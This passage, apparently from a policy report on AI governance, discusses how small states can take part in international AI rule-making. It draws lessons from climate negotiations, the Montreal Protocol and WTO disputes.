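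A small state's participation can also lend legitimacy to decisions that others make. Cai and Guan point out that developing countries have the most say in non-binding UN resolutions and the least in technical standards bodies and export control arrangements. A government could celebrate signing a summit declaration while a standards committee it cannot afford to attend decides how companies test their models.

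Countries have some protection against this because they can help negotiate a treaty and then refuse to sign it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, which gave them a chance to influence the text, but Okolo and Raji found that none of them had signed it by July 2025.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends continually assessing countries' participation and linking the results to their reputation, to discourage them from withdrawing arbitrarily. This could put useful pressure on a great power, but a poor country that missed meetings because it had only three AI officials might get the same bad rating as a rich one that chose to withdraw.

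Participation can encourage a country to import rules it cannot enforce. Cai and Guan warn that strict standards may turn into paperwork where regulators lack staff, and that countries may bear the costs before they have a local AI industry. Countries also combine data protection rules from Europe, cloud services from the United States and ethical principles from UNESCO. These sometimes conflict, and the national regulator has to reconcile them.

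### What small states have achieved in climate and trade talks

Small states have won some important victories in climate talks. The Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, lets its 39 members divide subjects among themselves, so that a country with three delegates does not have to follow everything. In 2015, island states and other vulnerable countries got the Paris Agreement to include the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C, with help from the Philippines as chair of a wider group, the Climate Vulnerable Forum. Island states had been asking for help with climate damage since 1991, and in 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for it.

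But getting a target into a treaty did not give the islands control over other countries' emissions. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a more encouraging example for supporters of small groups that later expand. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clear scope. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community initially signed it in 1987, but every UN member has since joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply with the main limits, and later a fund to help with the cost. Companies could also replace the banned chemicals, whereas a hospital may have no safer substitute for a frontier model.

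Trade talks show the value of having an alternative supplier. In 2001, developing countries persuaded the World Trade Organization (WTO) to confirm that governments could override drug patents to protect public health. Indian companies could already make many of the drugs cheaply, so the threat to use this right was credible. Open-weight models give AI buyers a similar alternative if they can run the models and manage the safeguards themselves.

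Antigua and Barbuda's experience is more discouraging. It won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 the WTO allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. This was too little to worry the United States, and the dispute dragged on for years without a settlement. Barbados could also struggle to collect if it won damages from an AI developer over a hacked bank.

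These precedents apply only partly to AI. Unlike most AI processes, climate and trade talks have treaties and give small states a formal role in decisions. The island states also shared an urgent interest and could unite around a limit of 1.5°C of warming. Governments have no comparable limit for AI, because the later summit declarations did not include the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

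Climate and AI differ even more in speed. The fund for climate damage took 31 years to win, while AI developers release new models every few months. Small states would therefore do better to start by asking for something governments and companies could grant quickly, such as the right to be warned of serious AI incidents at the same time as larger countries.
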